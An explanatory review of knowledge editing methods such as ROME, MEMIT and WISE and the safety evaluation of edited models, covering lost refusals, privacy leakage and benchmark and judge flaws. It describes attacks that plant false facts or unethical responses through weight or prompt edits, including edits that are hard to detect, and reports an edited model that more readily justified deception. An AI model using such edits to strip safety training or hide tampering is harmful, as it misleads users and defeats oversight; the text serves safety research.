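# Safety Risks of Knowledge Editing in Language Models: Harmful Compliance, Privacy Leakage and Lost Refusals

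## What is knowledge editing, and what is a refusal?

Knowledge editing, or model editing, changes what a trained language model outputs about chosen facts without retraining it. A language model generates text by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) using billions of learned numbers called weights. Most editing methods change a small share of these weights. The same weights also produce the model's refusals, which are responses that decline a request, such as one for help building a bomb. The safety questions are how editing affects a model trained to refuse harmful requests, and whether an edit meant to remove someone's personal data protects that person.

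### Why developers edit models

A language model can recall only what was in its training data, so it keeps giving the old answer after an officeholder changes or companies merge. It also states some things that were never true. Retraining would fix both problems, but it is too expensive a way to correct one name. Meta's LLaMA took 21 days on 2,048 processors and more than $2.4 million to train, according to *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022). A knowledge edit usually needs only one example. One well-known method changes 1% or less of the model's weights, according to *Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025).

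Privacy is a more recent motive for editing. Training text contains personal details, and models memorise some of them. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that can complete a sentence with Alice's phone number. Editing can replace that completion with something harmless, using little compute.

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. In "The Space Needle is in the city of Seattle", the subject is the Space Needle, the relation is "is in the city of" and the object is Seattle. An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object. Many experiments use a false object, such as Paris, because the model cannot have learned it beforehand, so any success must come from the edit. Each triple runs in only one direction. The model stores the reverse statement, which starts from Seattle,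 separately, so changing both takes two edits.

### The feed-forward layer as a store

Current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each have two main parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text. The feed-forward part processes each position separately. It multiplies the incoming vector (a list of numbers) by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

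In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed reading this part as a lookup table. Each row of the first matrix is a key that responds to some pattern in the text, and the matching row of the second is a value that the layer adds to its output when the key responds. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and showed experts the training passages that triggered each key most strongly. The experts found at least one recognisable pattern for every key, such as text ending in a time range. The values were harder to interpret. Even in the upper layers, a value's top-ranked word matched the word that came after its key's strongest triggering passage only about 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance.

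The editing literature uses a slightly different version of the idea. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the second matrix, $W$, as the whole store. The key $k$ is the vector that enters $W$ when the model reads the subject's name, and the value is the output, $v = Wk$.

To find the layers that matter for a fact, they used causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 statements that it could complete correctly. Then they added noise to the subject's name, which cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Finally, they restored one internal state at a time to its value before the noise. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 points on average. Feed-forward parts in the middle layers accounted for most of the effect at that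 position. Some facts do not fit this pattern. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive word was "Mitsubishi" and the last word hardly mattered.

Locate-then-edit methods build on this finding. They find the layers where the model recalls a fact and compute a small change to the weights there.

### The ROME update

Meng and colleagues based ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) on their tracing results. To alter one fact, the method first computes two vectors, then uses them to change one matrix in one layer.

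The key $k_*$ represents the subject. ROME computes it by running the model on the subject's name after each of about 50 short random openings and averaging the vectors that reach $W$ at the name's last token. The value $v_*$ represents the new fact. Without changing the model's weights, ROME uses gradient descent to find an output vector that would make the model give the new object, with a penalty for changing how the model describes the subject in general.

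What remains is to change $W$ so that it returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ and disturbs everything else as little as possible. Let the columns of a matrix $K$ be the keys that the layer already handles, and the columns of $V$ the matching values. Meng and colleagues assume that training has made $W$ the best least-squares fit between them, so that

$$WKK^\top = VK^\top .$$

The superscript $\top$ marks a transpose, which turns columns into rows. The edited matrix $\hat W$ should minimise the same squared error, $\|\hat WK - V\|^2$, under the condition $\hat Wk_* = v_*$. A Lagrange multiplier, here an unknown vector $\Lambda$, brings the condition into the minimisation. Setting the derivative to zero gives

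$$\hat WKK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top .$$

Now subtract the first equation from the second, and write $C$ for $KK^\top$ and $\Delta W$ for the weight change $\hat W - W$:

$$\Delta W\,C = \Lambda k_*^\top, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta W = \Lambda k_*^\top C^{-1},$$

where $C^{-1}$ is the inverse of $C$. To find $\Lambda$, apply the change to $k_*$ itself. The output there has to move by the residual, the gap between the value the edit needs and the value the layer gives now:

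$$r = v_* - Wk_* .$$

Hence $\Lambda\,(k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*) = r$. The bracket is a single number, and dividing by it gives the ROME update:

$$\Delta W = \frac{r\,k_*^\top C^{-1}}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*} .$$

The edit adds a multiple of the column $r$ to the output. The row $k_*^\top C^{-1}$ determines that multiple for each input, and the denominator scales it so that $k_*$ receives exactly $r$. Nobody has a full list of a model's keys, so ROME estimates $C$ once from a sample of Wikipedia text.

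A case with two-number vectors shows the arithmetic. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged, and let $k_* = (1,0)$ and $v_* = (1,-2)$. The layer now returns $Wk_* = (1,0)$, so $r = (1,-2)-(1,0) = (0,-2)$. The denominator is 1, and

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}0\\-2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\-2&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

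The edited matrix maps $(1,0)$ to $(1,-2)$, as intended. It still maps $(0,1)$, which is orthogonal to $k_*$, to itself. But the edit also changes the output for keys that partly overlap with $k_*$. The original matrix mapped $(0.6,0.8)$ to itself, while the edited one maps it to $(0.6,-0.4)$, because the edit adds 0.6 times the residual.

The matrix $C$ is meant to limit this spillover. Suppose the layer's existing keys were $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Then $C$ is no longer the identity, and the same formula gives a weight change with bottom row $(-2,2)$. The key $(1,1)$ now keeps its old output exactly, whereas the simpler update would have shifted it by the full residual. But the output for $(0,1)$, which was not among the existing keys, now shifts by $(0,2)$. The protection therefore depends on the sample used to compute $C$, and outputs for inputs unlike anything in that sample can change a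 good deal.

### How researchers score an edit

Three measures recur in nearly every paper, under varying names.

- **Efficacy** (or reliability): whether the edit takes, so that the model gives the new object when prompted with the edited statement.
- **Generalization**: whether the new answer holds under rephrasing. Some recent definitions are stricter. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also counts questions whose answers logically depend on the edited fact.
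- **Locality** (or specificity): whether unrelated answers stay the same.

An edit's scores depend on how the benchmark measures these properties. CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false edits that Meng and colleagues compiled, counts an edit as effective if the new object becomes more probable than the old one, which is a lenient test. It measures locality on closely related subjects. For example, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, the model should still place the Louvre in Paris. The older zsRE question set uses a randomly chosen, unrelated fact instead. Meng and colleagues found that this detects damage poorly because spillover mostly affects related subjects.

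On CounterFact, with the 6-billion-weight model GPT-J, ROME reached 99.9% efficacy and 99.1% generalization. The edited model answered 78.9% of the neighbour questions correctly, compared with 83.0% for the unedited model. Plain fine-tuning, which here meant further training on the new statement, matched ROME's efficacy, but the model then answered only 10.3% of the neighbour questions correctly. In another test, the edit changed Pierre Curie's profession from physicist to physician. Models edited with two rival methods then also wrote that Robert Millikan, another physicist, worked in medicine, but the model edited with ROME did not.

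These questions are all about facts, and none is a request that the model should refuse. An edit could therefore score perfectly on all three measures and still make the model less safe. Measuring any loss of safety requires separate safety benchmarks.

### From one fact to thousands

ROME handles a single fact at a time, and its authors meant it as a research tool. MEMIT extends the calculation to batches. Where ROME insists that the new pair fit exactly, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, minimise the combined error over old and new pairs, and they spread the change across several layers (six of them in GPT-J). The batch formula is

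$$\Delta W = RK_1^\top\,(C + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1},$$

with the new keys stacked in $K_1$ and their residuals in $R$. Here $C$ carries an adjustable factor that, as *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) explains, sets how strongly the model holds on to old associations relative to new ones. With 10,000 real-world facts from zsRE, MEMIT reached 96.7% efficacy on GPT-J. ROME, applied to the same facts one after another, managed 21.0%.

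That last figure points to a weakness of the whole family, which is that side effects accumulate when the operator edits the same model repeatedly, known as sequential editing. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) still lists this as a key challenge, because repeated updates erode even basic language understanding. AlphaEdit, the best-known response, adds a null-space projection, which restricts the weight change so that it has no effect on a chosen set of inputs. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) drew that set from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. After 2,000 sequential edits to the 8-billion-weight LLaMA3, efficacy on CounterFact was 98.9% with AlphaEdit, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT and 64.4% for ROME.

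Locality still fell, from 89.5% before editing to 67.9%, because the guarantee covers the sampled inputs and the neighbour questions lie partly outside them. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed the original editing scores and found that performance was stable up to 3,000 edits but degraded after about 5,000. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) describes a newer add-on, REVIVE, which filters out the parts of each update that would disturb the dominant directions of the original weights. REVIVE substantially preserved general abilities in tests of up to 20,000 edits.

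### Methods that leave the original weights alone

Other families avoid overwriting the store. (One exception is the meta-learning family, with MEND as the usual example: it trains a second network to predict a suitable weight change.)

In-context editing puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, so the edit lasts only while the text remains in the prompt. *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced IKE, which puts the new fact and 32 worked examples before each question. Some examples show the model how to repeat a new fact, and others show how to apply it to a rephrased question or leave an unrelated answer alone. On GPT-J, IKE came close to ROME, with 95.2% against 99.6% on rephrased prompts and 77.0% against 78.5% on neighbours. *Knowledge Updating?* (2025) argues that all updates should work through added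 context because changing parameters can do more harm than good.

GRACE attaches a small codebook to one layer. Each entry pairs a stored internal state with a replacement output, which is used only when a new input's internal state falls within a set distance of the stored one. WISE (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) copies the second feed-forward matrix of one layer into a side memory and writes the edits there. A router measures how differently the copy and the original respond to an input and sends the input through the copy only if the difference is large enough.

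Wang and colleagues compared these designs on zsRE questions after 1,000 sequential edits to LLaMA-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | Where the edit sits | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | original weights, one layer | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| MEMIT | original weights, several layers | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| GRACE | codebook beside a layer | 0.93 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
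| WISE | side copy of one matrix | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

This comparison comes from the paper that introduced WISE, and it tested ROME and MEMIT on a task that neither was built for. The GRACE row is more informative. GRACE's codebook leaves all unrelated answers unchanged, but it usually fails to apply the edit when the question is rephrased, because the rephrased question produces an internal state too far from the stored one.

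### How models learn to refuse

In pretraining, the long first phase of training, a language model learns to predict text but isn't specifically trained to refuse requests. Developers train it to do so afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on sample requests paired with the responses they want, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training makes the preferred kind of response more probable. A model trained in this way to be helpful and to decline harmful requests is called an aligned model. It can still fail through harmful compliance, which is giving usable help with a request it should refuse, or through over-refusal, which is declining a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one.

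Both kinds of training change the model's weights. A trained refusal is ordinary output. Training has made the opening words of "I can't help with that" more probable than the opening words of an answer. A company can put separate filters around its model, and a weight edit would not change those, but the refusal itself has no module of its own that an editor could avoid.

Several recent findings suggest that refusal behaviour depends on relatively few components. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) traces safety behaviour to a sparse set of "safety neurons", and *EVA* (2026) cites work in which adjusting a small fraction of neurons was enough to align a model. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) found that deliberately changing the weights of a 320-billion-weight model along one internal direction undid its refusal of 546 out of 799 harmful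 prompts. That attack targeted refusals, which a factual edit does not. Still, ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit rewrite matrices that help process every prompt, including harmful requests, so a factual edit could also affect refusals. GRACE and WISE make this less likely, because the original weights still handle any input that the codebook or the router does not pick out.

### Three cases to keep apart

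Papers on the safety of editing study three situations that call for different tests.

In an ordinary edit with side effects, the operator only wants to correct a fact and nothing in the edit is harmful, but the model may afterwards comply with harmful requests that it used to refuse. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *SAME* that sequential updating with locate-then-edit methods can introduce safety risks of this sort. The natural test is to give the model the same harmful requests before and after editing.

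An edit whose new "fact" is an unethical answer or misinformation is usually an attack. Youssef and colleagues describe experiments in which Hazra and colleagues used ROME to write an unethical response into a model, which then gave more unethical responses on other topics as well. A harmful answer on the edited topic shows only that the edit worked, so the spread to other topics is the evidence about the model's safety training. Keeping the weights fixed doesn't prevent such attacks, because other researchers used IKE, which works through the prompt alone, to get biased and false statements past safety training.

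An edit meant to delete private data may not involve refusals at all. Its success depends on whether anyone can still extract Alice's number. A high efficacy score doesn't establish this, because it shows only that the model now answers the tested prompt differently. The edit can also leave a trace in the weights. In the ROME formula, every row of the weight change is a multiple of the same vector, $k_*^\top C^{-1}$, which derives from the subject's key. Sun and colleagues showed that someone who has the weights from before and after such an edit can use this regularity to work out whose data the operator tried to remove.

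## How is the safety of an edited model measured?

Locality tests use factual questions, so a high score is not evidence that a model still refuses harmful requests. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), for example, pairs an edit about whom Grete Stern married with a question about the age of a London clock tower. A failed edit can also score high on locality, because it usually leaves the model's other answers unchanged too.

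### Comparing the same prompts before and after

A before-and-after test needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and a count of how many responses changed in each direction, because totals alone can hide changes. If a model helps with 20 of 200 harmful requests both before and after an edit, the edit may have had no effect, or the model may have started helping with ten requests and stopped helping with ten others.

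Here is an invented result for 200 harmful requests. It includes garbled text as a third outcome because editing can damage a model so badly that it outputs repetition or nonsense.

| | Refused after | Complied after | Garbled after | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused before | 150 | 12 | 18 | 180 |
| Complied before | 3 | 14 | 3 | 20 |
| Total after | 153 | 26 | 21 | 200 |

Twelve requests went from refusal to compliance and three went the other way. If the edit had no effect on refusals, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 3.5% of the time, so the result is moderate evidence of harm. Harmless requests need a separate table, where a change from compliance to refusal counts as new over-refusal.

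Some of these changes would have happened without any edit. Models normally choose each token partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an aligned model, and used a judge model to score how specific and convincing each answer was. By those scores, the model gave useful harmful help on none of the requests with one attempt each, but on half of them with 100 attempts each and the same wording. Evaluators therefore have to test the unedited model twice to see how many responses change by chance. They also have to give the edited and unedited models the same number of attempts, because a request with a 1% chance of getting help on each independent attempt has about a 60% chance of getting it at least once in 90 attempts.

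The other control is a random edit, which changes the same matrices by the same amount but in a random direction. If refusals fall as much as they did after the real edit, any change of that size would have weakened them, and the content of the real edit is not the cause. If refusals stay at their original level, the drop came from something specific to the real edit.

### Which benchmarks test refusal

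XSTest, HarmBench and StrongREJECT all contain requests that a model should refuse. ToxiGen and TruthfulQA are also safety benchmarks, but they test other things.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the only one of the five built to catch over-refusal. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts that differ from them as little as possible ("kill a person"). With its original default instructions, Llama 2 refused every unsafe prompt, but it also fully refused 38% of the safe ones and partly refused another 21.6%. An early Mistral model answered nearly all the safe prompts and most of the unsafe ones. An edit could make a model refuse more or refuse less, and a test with only harmful requests would count a shift towards blanket refusal as an improvement. The prompts are short single questions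 in English, though, and Röttger and colleagues warn that a good score does not establish that a model is safe.

*HarmBench* (2024) is a framework for comparing attacks on refusal training with defences against them, and its first release covered 18 attack methods and 33 models. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), HarmBench sorts harmful behaviours by topic, such as cybercrime or misinformation, and by form. Some of its requests place the harmful intent inside a realistic story or personal situation, which makes models considerably more likely to comply. A tester can give an edited model these requests on their own to see whether it still refuses, or combine them with attacks to see whether the edit has made those attacks more likely to succeed.

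StrongREJECT has 313 forbidden prompts in six categories. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, checked that current models from the major providers refused all of them. That matters for a before-and-after test, because a request that the unedited model already answers cannot reveal a lost refusal. They also chose questions with checkable answers, so that a judge can tell real help from an empty performance of it. A response gets

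$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2},$$

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings start on a scale from 1 to 5 and are then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A non-refusal with ratings of 4 for specific and 3 for convincing becomes (0.75 + 0.5)/2, or about 0.63.

*ToxiGen* (2022) is a set of more than 274,000 machine-written statements, some hateful and some benign, that mention 13 minority groups. It is used to train and test hate-speech detectors. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, using 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of them. The best model at the time was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Both sets can reveal side effects of editing, and TruthfulQA is an obvious choice after an edit has inserted false facts. But neither measures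 whether a model complies with harmful requests, so an edited model could keep its scores on both and still help with every request in StrongREJECT.

### Judges disagree, and garbled text confuses them

Measuring safety requires deciding whether each response is a refusal. People do this best, but they are slow. A rule-based judge searches for phrases such as "I cannot". A model judge is a second language model that reads the request and the response and classifies or scores them.

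Röttger and colleagues compared all three methods. On the unsafe prompts, their human annotators found that the Mistral model refused, wholly or in part, 36% of the time. GPT-4 as judge put the figure at 27.5%, and phrase matching put it at 7.5%, because the model's refusals often didn't contain the phrases being matched. Phrase matching also counted a helpful answer about disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because it began "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster". GPT-4 refused to classify 11 of the worst responses. The automatic judges still ranked the models in the same order as the annotators did, so they are adequate for comparing very different models. But a factual edit may change the refusal rate by only a few points, and an error of 28 points would hide that change unless the error were the same before and after the edit. It may not be the same, since an edit could also change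 how a model words its refusals.

Souly and colleagues tested the judges against 1,361 responses that people had rated from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful). A phrase matcher's scores were too high by 0.48 on average. It also ranked 17 kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around refusal training) in roughly the opposite order to the human ratings, with a rank correlation of −0.39. The classifier released with HarmBench had a rank correlation of 0.82 and almost no average bias. StrongREJECT's own scoring reached 0.85, with a slightly smaller typical error. Souly and colleagues developed StrongREJECT, but the gap between phrase matching and the two better judges is too wide for that to matter much.

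Judges still disagree. Nguyen and colleagues tested a translation-based jailbreak on three models and measured success rates of 96.0% with phrase matching, 62.7% with a trained classifier and 2.7% with a model that followed StrongREJECT's instructions. They read 50 of one model's responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor any help to an attacker. No judge was always the strictest. For a jailbreak based on fiction, the classifier found no successes, while the StrongREJECT-style judge found a 37.3% success rate. Determining which judge is wrong requires human labels for a sample of responses.

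Garbled text is the hardest output to score when testing an edited model. In the invented table above, harmful responses rose from 20 to 26, but phrase matching would also count the 21 garbled responses as harmful and report a rise to 47. StrongREJECT's formula instead gives incoherent text a score of 0, the same as a refusal, which is reasonable for measuring how much an attacker gains. If editing damaged a model so badly that it produced only garbled text, phrase matching would rate it completely unsafe and StrongREJECT would rate it perfectly safe. XSTest's rules do not help, because they count any direct attempt to answer as compliance, however inaccurate or irrelevant. Testers therefore need to count garbled responses separately, on harmless prompts as well as harmful ones.

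### EditRisk-Bench: a benchmark for malicious edits

*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, May 2026) combines several existing datasets to test what happens when an attacker edits a model. It divides the risks into three categories.

- **Misinformation** has 5,936 items: common-sense errors, specialist errors, and false or updated facts that the model must combine to answer a longer question.
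- **Bias** has 127 items, on race, gender, religion, sexual orientation and disability.
- **Safety violations** has 800 items, which come from BehaviorBench, a dataset about steering the ethical behaviour of AI agents.

For the main comparison they used ROME, MEMIT, IKE, WISE and the older Knowledge Neurons (KN), which edits individual units in the feed-forward layers. They tested five open models, from GPT-2 XL to Qwen2.5-7B, and also put false facts into the prompts of GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1. The next table gives edit success, then locality, in percent, for single false facts in three of the open models. Before editing, these models gave the false answers 21% to 24% of the time.

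| Method | Llama3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| KN | 21.09 / 95.80 | 23.84 / 95.88 | 21.08 / 94.69 |
| ROME | 99.11 / 41.72 | 87.23 / 50.34 | 99.35 / 41.46 |
| MEMIT | 72.06 / 36.81 | 89.56 / 43.84 | 99.31 / 42.33 |
| IKE | 60.33 / 64.13 | 77.79 / 66.38 | 86.99 / 54.70 |
| WISE | 100 / 100 | 99.40 / 100 | 99.88 / 100 |

KN had high locality because its edits failed, so they had little effect on unrelated answers. ROME usually planted the false fact but changed more than half of the unrelated answers on two of the three models. WISE appears to plant the false fact every time without changing any unrelated answers. This is the most worrying result if the editor is an attacker, because such an edit would be hard to notice.

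The planted facts were less effective when a question needed several of them. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, ROME raised recall of the individual false facts to 100%, but the share of multi-step questions that the model answered as the attacker intended rose only from 15.62% to 20.96%. With WISE, that share rose from 13.32% to 47.87%.

The table in Mao and colleagues' paper doesn't really support their conclusion that in-context methods attack more effectively than methods that edit parameters. They count WISE as an in-context method, although it writes its edits into a side copy of a weight matrix. IKE, which works through the prompt alone, had lower edit success than ROME on all three models, though better locality.

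The benchmark is also less informative about refusals than readers might expect from its name. Its main result tables report on misinformation. Mao and colleagues write that the pattern also holds for bias and safety violations, but they do not break down edit success for those categories in the same way. The 800 safety items carry labels such as virtue, justice and deontology (duty-based ethics). They test whether an edit can change a moral judgement, not whether an aligned model still declines a request for a weapon. None of the data concerns personal information, so the benchmark cannot test an edit meant to protect someone's privacy.

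Near-perfect edit scores also call for caution. Yang and colleagues found that the standard test gives the model much of the answer, in two ways that don't occur in real use. If the target is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the test supplies the correct earlier tokens before the model predicts each next one, a technique called teacher forcing. It also stops the output at the length of the target.

They therefore made single edits to Llama-3-8B, let the model write freely until it stopped by itself, and had another model judge the answers. On zsRE questions, efficacy fell from 99.6% to 82.0% for ROME and from 85.9% to 9.1% for WISE. The edited model often gave the right answer, then repeated it or added something false. Mao and colleagues ran their editing methods with the same toolkit, EasyEdit, so the 100% for WISE may not match what a user would see.

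Measured locality also falls when the model writes freely. Yang and colleagues used WISE to make 1,000 edits to the chat version of LLaMA-2-7B, with questions from their own test set. They measured a locality of 0.68 under the standard scoring and 0.18 with free writing. Both are well below the 1.00 that WISE's developers had reported. Free writing is even more important in a safety test, because harmful help usually takes the form of a long answer, and a model that begins with "Sure" and then collapses into repetition has not given that help.

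### Looking for changes that nobody listed in advance

Every benchmark so far starts from a list of things that might go wrong. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues tried to do without such a list in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, also from May 2026. They used ROME to change ten minor facts in Llama3-8B, one after another. One edit, for example, changed Abel Seyler's place of death to Tirana. The edits did well on the usual measures, with 98.3% efficacy and 80.3% of neighbouring facts intact.

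The edits also barely changed scores on a conventional personality test, which moved by about 0.015 on average. The test presents statements in 135 categories, from agreeableness to a desire for power, and measures the probability that the model's next word is "Yes" rather than "No".

Pope and colleagues then had both models respond to the same statements in free text. For each category, a strong language model (GPT-5) read 20 responses from each model and wrote a hypothesis about how the two differed. Another language model then used the hypothesis to rate which of the two models a new response fitted better, without being told which had written it. The hypothesis passed only if these ratings separated the two models better than chance, after correction for testing many hypotheses. On average, 41 of the 135 hypotheses passed.

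The clearest change was that the edited model kept changing the subject to the politics of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union. When asked to complete sentences about actors, it described them as exiles, prisoners or victims of assassination. Tirana and Tajikistan were among the ten edited answers, so this looks like spillover from the edits. The model also turned open questions into surveys with rating scales.

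The third change was in ethical reasoning, where the edited model justified harm or deception more readily and more often endorsed maximising utility and dominance. A yes/no test can miss this change because two models may give the same answer but very different reasons for it.

The ethical shift was much weaker than the topic drift. A common measure of separation is the chance that a random response from one model gets a higher rating than a random response from the other, so 0.5 means the judge's ratings do not distinguish the models. The hypothesis about actors and politics scored 0.88, while one about treating deception as a means to good ends scored 0.58.

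The method does not seem to produce spurious differences. It found none of the 135 when Pope and colleagues applied it to a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. However, the count depends on the judge. Across three sets of prompts, an average of 29 hypotheses passed for the edited model with the main judge, but only 14 and 17 with two others. Pope and colleagues also note that the method examines typical responses and can miss rare failures, which is a serious gap if an edited model gives harmful help only occasionally. Their comparison did not include a random weight change of the same size, so it's unclear whether the ethical shift came from these particular edits or would follow any similar change.

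Llama3-8B is also a base model, so it was pretrained but not trained to refuse. The experiment therefore cannot show how many refusals an aligned model would lose after the same ten edits.

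## Do ordinary factual edits weaken refusals?

Li, Liu and colleagues concluded in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (October 2024) that even a few dozen harmless edits compromise a model's safety, even if the model was trained to be safe. Their evidence is weak, but it shows how easily a broken model can score as a safer one.

They applied CounterFact edits one at a time to the base and chat versions of two open models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The safety results cover ROME, MEMIT, MEND, Knowledge Neurons and PMET, a close relative of MEMIT. The measures of safety were TruthfulQA and ToxiGen. They also tracked general ability with tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. These are the percentages of correct answers for the chat version of Mistral:

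| Edits | TruthfulQA | ToxiGen | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2 | 49.0 | 53.5 |
| ROME, 20 | 38.7 | 47.4 | 53.1 |
| ROME, 50 | 26.4 | 45.0 | 41.2 |
| ROME, 100 | 28.3 | 52.5 | 18.8 |
| MEMIT, 20 | 39.2 | 49.1 | 53.6 |
| MEMIT, 50 | 38.1 | 47.7 | 53.3 |
| MEMIT, 100 | 23.5 | 58.4 | 0.0 |

In the first 20 edits with ROME or MEMIT, no safety score on any of the four models moved by more than about three points. Safety dropped clearly after 50 edits with ROME, but MMLU also fell by 12 points, so the model was getting worse in general. After 50 edits with MEMIT, neither safety nor general ability had changed much.

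After 100 edits, several ToxiGen scores improved. Li and colleagues suspected that this happened because the edits had damaged the models, and their results support this. The model with the highest ToxiGen score in the experiment, 58.4%, scored zero on MMLU. MMLU required the model to write an answer, which it could no longer do. ToxiGen only compared the probabilities of two labels, so the model could still get a score.

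The broken models also repeatedly scored exactly 56.67% or 43.33%, which add up to 100%, as you would expect if each model gave every statement the same label. The unedited base models scored 42.8% and 42.5%, so they may already have been giving nearly every statement the same label. A smaller problem is that there seems to be a copying error in PMET's safety scores on the Llama 2 base model. They are nearly identical to ROME's at every edit count, even though after 100 edits the model's MMLU score was intact with PMET and close to zero with ROME.

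After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models answered any input with an empty string or random characters. Li and colleagues call this the muting effect. A muted model neither helps with harmful requests nor refuses them. Knowledge Neurons had a similar effect on Llama 2 after only ten edits. The edited model answered a maths question by repeating "in the English".

Neither TruthfulQA nor ToxiGen measures refusal. The experiment does show that some methods ruin a model within 100 edits, and that a safety score can rise while this happens.

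### What a single edit can do

A few months earlier, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Arithmetic*, had tested actual harmful requests. They used ROME to make single harmless edits to the chat version of Llama 2 7B, then sent it the requests in five collections and had GPT-4 judge the responses. The share of unsafe responses rose on all five, from 19.8% to 25.2% on AdvBench, from 8.5% to 13.5% on DangerousQA and from 31.6% to 38.4% on NicheHazardQA. It rose by only 1.2 points on HarmfulQA and HEx-PHI.

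A rise of five or more points from one edit would be alarming if it were typical, but the edits came from a set of about 40 that Hazra and colleagues put together to show that harmless edits can weaken safety. The questions were harmless in themselves, but their topics included hate speech, threats, cruelty and racism. An edit about where someone was born may weaken safety much less. The experiment shows that a harmless edit can make a model less safe, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

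The starting figures are also surprisingly high. The unedited Llama 2 gave unsafe responses to 42% of HEx-PHI requests, which is hard to reconcile with its refusal of every unsafe XSTest prompt. The prompts differ, and the instructions given to the model may differ too, but a lenient judge could also explain part of the gap.

Hazra and colleagues also measured over-refusal with XSTest. The unedited model refused 17.8% of the safe prompts and the edited one 16.1%. The difference is only a few prompts, but like the other results, it suggests that the edited model is slightly more likely to answer any kind of prompt.

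### From hundreds of edits to thousands

The best evidence on long runs of ordinary edits comes from the *SAME* paper by Wang and colleagues, who first tested existing methods without their own correction. They edited CounterFact facts into two aligned models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using MEMIT, AlphaEdit and NSE (a locate-then-edit method designed for sequential editing). They then asked the edited models malicious questions and used a trained classifier to judge whether each response was unsafe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses.

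| Edits | Llama, NSE | Llama, MEMIT | Llama, AlphaEdit | Qwen, NSE | Qwen, MEMIT | Qwen, AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 9.7 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 500 | 13.0 | 12.4 | 12.3 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 13.0 | 12.4 | 14.0 | 7.4 | 8.7 | 9.6 |
| 1,500 | 13.1 | 12.7 | 16.7 | 10.1 | 8.3 | 9.9 |
| 2,000 | 13.0 | 13.3 | 21.0 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 14.0 |
| 2,500 | 16.4 | 14.9 | 17.9 | 12.0 | 9.9 | 12.6 |
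| 3,000 | – | – | – | 13.4 | 9.7 | 15.6 |
| 3,500 | – | – | – | 17.4 | 10.7 | collapsed |

These rates measure unsafe responses, which are not quite the same as lost refusals. If a model stops refusing but gives a vague or useless answer, the classifier may still count that answer as safe, so it could miss some lost refusals.

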